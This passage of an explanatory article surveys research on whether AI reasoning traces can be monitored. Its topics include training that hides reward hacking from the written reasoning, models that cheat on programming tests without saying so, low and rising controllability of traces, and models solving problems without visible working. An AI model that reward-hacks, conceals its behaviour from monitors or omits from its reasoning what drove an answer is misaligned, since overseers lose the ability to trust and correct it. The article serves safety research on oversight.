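The closest parallel in a distilled model is an experiment by Dang and colleagues, who taught R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrong answers to letter-counting questions. In both cases the model had learned an answer that its reasoning contradicted, and it wrote more as a result. The distilled model learned its wrong answers by imitation, so this kind of conflict can develop without reinforcement learning.

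Mythos Preview also got into loops that look more like the students' loops. When Anthropic asked it to prove an algebraic inequality that can't be proved, it settled on a trivial special case and went through that approach 56 times. In another test, a command-line tool returned no output, and the model made 847 attempts to get around the problem. A large model can repeat itself too, but no correct step existed in these two cases, whereas the students often looped on competition problems that their teachers or other models could solve.

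### Frustration in the text and in the activations

Anthropic also looked for internal features related to emotion in Opus 4.6. A feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, and a feature for frustration was active in some of these cases. The frustration feature was also active when the model was stuck but not thrashing, such as when it tried to solve an integral and arrived at I = I.

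Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's activations over 40 cases of thrashing. Representations of "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. Representations of "safe", "content" and "calm" showed the opposite pattern.

This is more direct evidence of an internal counterpart to written distress than most studies of "Wait" provide, but it is still a correlation. A model has to represent frustration to continue frustrated text, so the activations could partly reflect what the model has already written. The rise at the first wrong answer is harder to explain this way, because most of the outbursts come later.

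The text also doesn't always show when these features are active. The panic feature of Opus 4.6 was active in many long traces that expressed no distress. The features don't track whether the work is correct, either. Towards the end of Mythos Preview's attempt on the unprovable inequality, representations of "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose while it confidently presented a wrong proof, so the confident text may have reflected the model's internal state.

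### What a penalty on the written reasoning changed

A developer can change how a trace looks without changing the behaviour behind it. Google found an example in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

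Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

The model may have openly discussed only about 10% fewer hacks, even though the terms declined by 61%. Suppose the run began with 1,000 hacks and their number rose in proportion to the signs in the solutions, to 1,260. Silent hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, and mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. The terms may have declined faster because the model discussed its hacks more briefly. Anyone who relied on a count of the terms would have concluded that hacking had become much rarer, when it had become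 more common.

In a comparable run where the reasoning wasn't scored, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. This comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking.

Words of doubt pose the same problem. If a developer penalises "Wait", the word will become rarer whether or not the model has become more certain. Kim and colleagues did this to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and its accuracy fell. DeepSeek pushed R1's traces in the opposite direction by choosing a conversational style for them. Readers cannot infer either model's confidence from how often it hesitates, because the training acted on the words.

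Accidentally grading the reasoning doesn't always have a large effect. OpenAI also did this, investigated the affected models, and concluded that substantial damage to monitorability was unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepts this conclusion. The reviewer writes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have added. The results of the two accidents are compatible, since the effect presumably depends on how strong the penalty is and how often it applies.

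### How much control a model has over its trace

Google's run shows that training can change what a model writes about its own behaviour. But in March 2026 OpenAI found that most models are bad at changing what they write in their reasoning on request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduces more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing it only in lower-case letters or ending every sentence with a given word. The controllability score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

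Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in the trace that they were failing to follow the instruction and then kept failing, so they had understood it. The same thing happens in thrashing, where the model correctly describes a mistake and then makes another. Written self-correction can therefore be accurate and still have no effect, in large commercial models as well as small distilled ones.

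Larger models had somewhat more control, and all models had less when they reasoned for longer. Telling a model that someone was monitoring its reasoning raised the score slightly. In one small open model, a version of OLMo-3 trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, controllability fell more than tenfold during training.

OpenAI considers the low scores good news, because a model that can't write its reasoning in lower case probably can't disguise it either. But following a harmless instruction about style is only a proxy for whether a model with a bad goal could and would hide it. OpenAI also says it doesn't know why the scores are low or whether they will stay low. At least one model has scored above 15.4%. Cheng writes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, which nobody noticed at its release because the test did not yet exist.

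A model with a low controllability score may still leave things out of its trace. In the hint experiments, models often failed to mention the hint that had changed their answer, although nobody had asked them to hide it. A low score is therefore evidence against deliberate disguise, but it is little help in judging whether a trace is incomplete for ordinary reasons.

### What training on copied traces can change

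Eight months later, OpenAI researchers studied how the different stages of development affect monitorability (Pachocki et al., 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*). They used two proxies, controllability and how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning.

The proxies correspond to the two reasons Korbak and colleagues give for expecting a trace to be informative. The first is that a model has to write down intermediate results to solve some problems, but there are fewer of these problems as the model becomes able to do more without writing. The second is that models tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't have to. An observer relies on this tendency when the model could solve a problem without writing, and a model with more control over its trace could more easily depart from it.

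Pachocki and colleagues found that some changes of architecture and lower perplexity in the base model both improve reasoning without a written trace. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Lowering perplexity is the main aim of the first stage of training, so developers weaken the protection that written traces provide simply by building better base models. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with better reasoning without a trace, and asks all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models.

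Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can each increase controllability, which is how readily a model's reasoning follows instructions. The second matters most for distilled models, since they are trained on such text. Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) show in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* that imitation alone can increase controllability. They took mathematics problems that the open model GPT-OSS-20B had solved correctly, had GPT-5.5 rewrite its traces in the voices of various characters, and fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on the results. The model then became better at following other kinds of instructions about its reasoning, which the training had not included. Imitating traces can therefore change a student's controllability as well as its wording and its habit of rechecking, although ordinary traces that haven't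 been rewritten to fit an instruction may not increase controllability.

The line between distilled and deployed models is also blurred, because training a new model on an older model's traces is distillation, whatever the new model's size. Findings about copied habits may therefore apply to large commercial models to the extent that their training data include other models' reasoning. Outsiders can rarely tell how much of the data that is.

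The two OpenAI studies seem to conflict on reinforcement learning, which lowered controllability in the March study but can raise it according to the November one. The March result comes from a single small model trained only on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Training on varied tasks with many instructions could well have a different effect, but neither result supports a general rule about reinforcement learning.

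Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem in its activations may still write out its reasoning faithfully, and a model that can control its trace may have no incentive to do so. They still expect the combined trends to make more capable models harder to monitor through their traces.

### Rewarding a trace for being informative

If training can loosen the connection between trace and output, it may also be able to tighten it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its trace carries information about its output. For each prompt the model writes *n* traces with an output after each. The reward for trace zᵢ and output oᵢ on prompt x is

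rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) [ log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log ( (1/n) Σₖ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ],

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own trace with how likely it is, on average, after all *n* traces for the same prompt.

For example, if a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three other traces, the average is 0.3 and the reward is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the output has a probability of 0.9 after all four traces, the reward is zero, because its own trace makes it no more likely than the others do.

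The reward for informative traces has a cap, so the training concentrates on the least informative ones. The training also penalizes the model if it starts to produce different outputs after the same trace, which discourages it from giving its words new private meanings. The reward does not involve a monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular one.

In the first test, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces and then tried to repair the damage. A language model rated how complete and how readable each trace was, on a scale from 0 to 4, and the researchers combined the two ratings into a monitorability score.

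| Test set | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The losses were small, so recovering 56.3% of the loss on GPQA-Diamond means a gain of only about 0.18 points on the four-point scale. The first two columns of scores also matter for attempts to cut hesitation by stopping a trace early or banning "Wait". These methods aim to save tokens with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy doesn't measure whether an observer can still follow the reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* likewise found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. Some text that looks redundant to a user may therefore be useful to a monitor, though neither result is specific to rechecks.

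The second test started from a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests without revealing it. A monitor that read its traces caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training, the monitor caught 37.4%, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. The model's cheating rate also fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, so some of the improvement came from a change in behaviour rather than from more open descriptions of the same behaviour.

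In a summary of the work, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report that the method also helped models with undamaged traces. Traces and outputs became more consistent, and the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer. This is faithfulness in the first sense, where the answer depends on the written steps.

The reward doesn't guarantee the other two. A trace that ends with "so the answer is 10" strongly predicts an output of 10, even if the real reason for the answer was a professor's note that the trace omits. The formula also doesn't directly reward accurate doubt. A "probably" raises the reward only if it makes the output that follows more predictable. Developers could in principle use a related reward that compares written doubt with the results of forced answering, but that would be a different method from the one tested here.

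### The trend in the newest models

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release and has tracked the properties that monitoring depends on. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

One of its measurements is a version of OpenAI's first proxy. The testers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working, and measured difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6. Both times are estimates. Part of the jump may come from Astra's architecture. According to a press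 report cited by draganover, the model runs its layers repeatedly, which would let late results return to the early layers without any written text.

This widens the range of problems for which written reasoning may be unnecessary. Boppana and colleagues' results suggest that it was often unnecessary for the full R1 on easy questions. If Astra can do 40 minutes of a student's work without writing out its reasoning, a "Wait" in its trace on a ten-minute problem does not necessarily mean that the answer was still undecided at that point. The small distilled models are a poor guide here, because they have to work out in writing much of what a larger model can do internally. But a model that can answer without a trace may still use the trace when it writes one, as Lanham and colleagues' results on logic questions showed.

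The institute also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, as 凤凰网 reports. They still struggle to do this consistently over tens of thousands of words. The result applies to explicit instructions, and the institute gives no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

OpenAI's own tests also suggest that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessors, and the company acknowledges this in the model's system card, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes. OpenAI writes that it relies mainly on the model's underlying alignment to prevent harm and treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection. The post argues that the company plays down how much monitorability has been lost.
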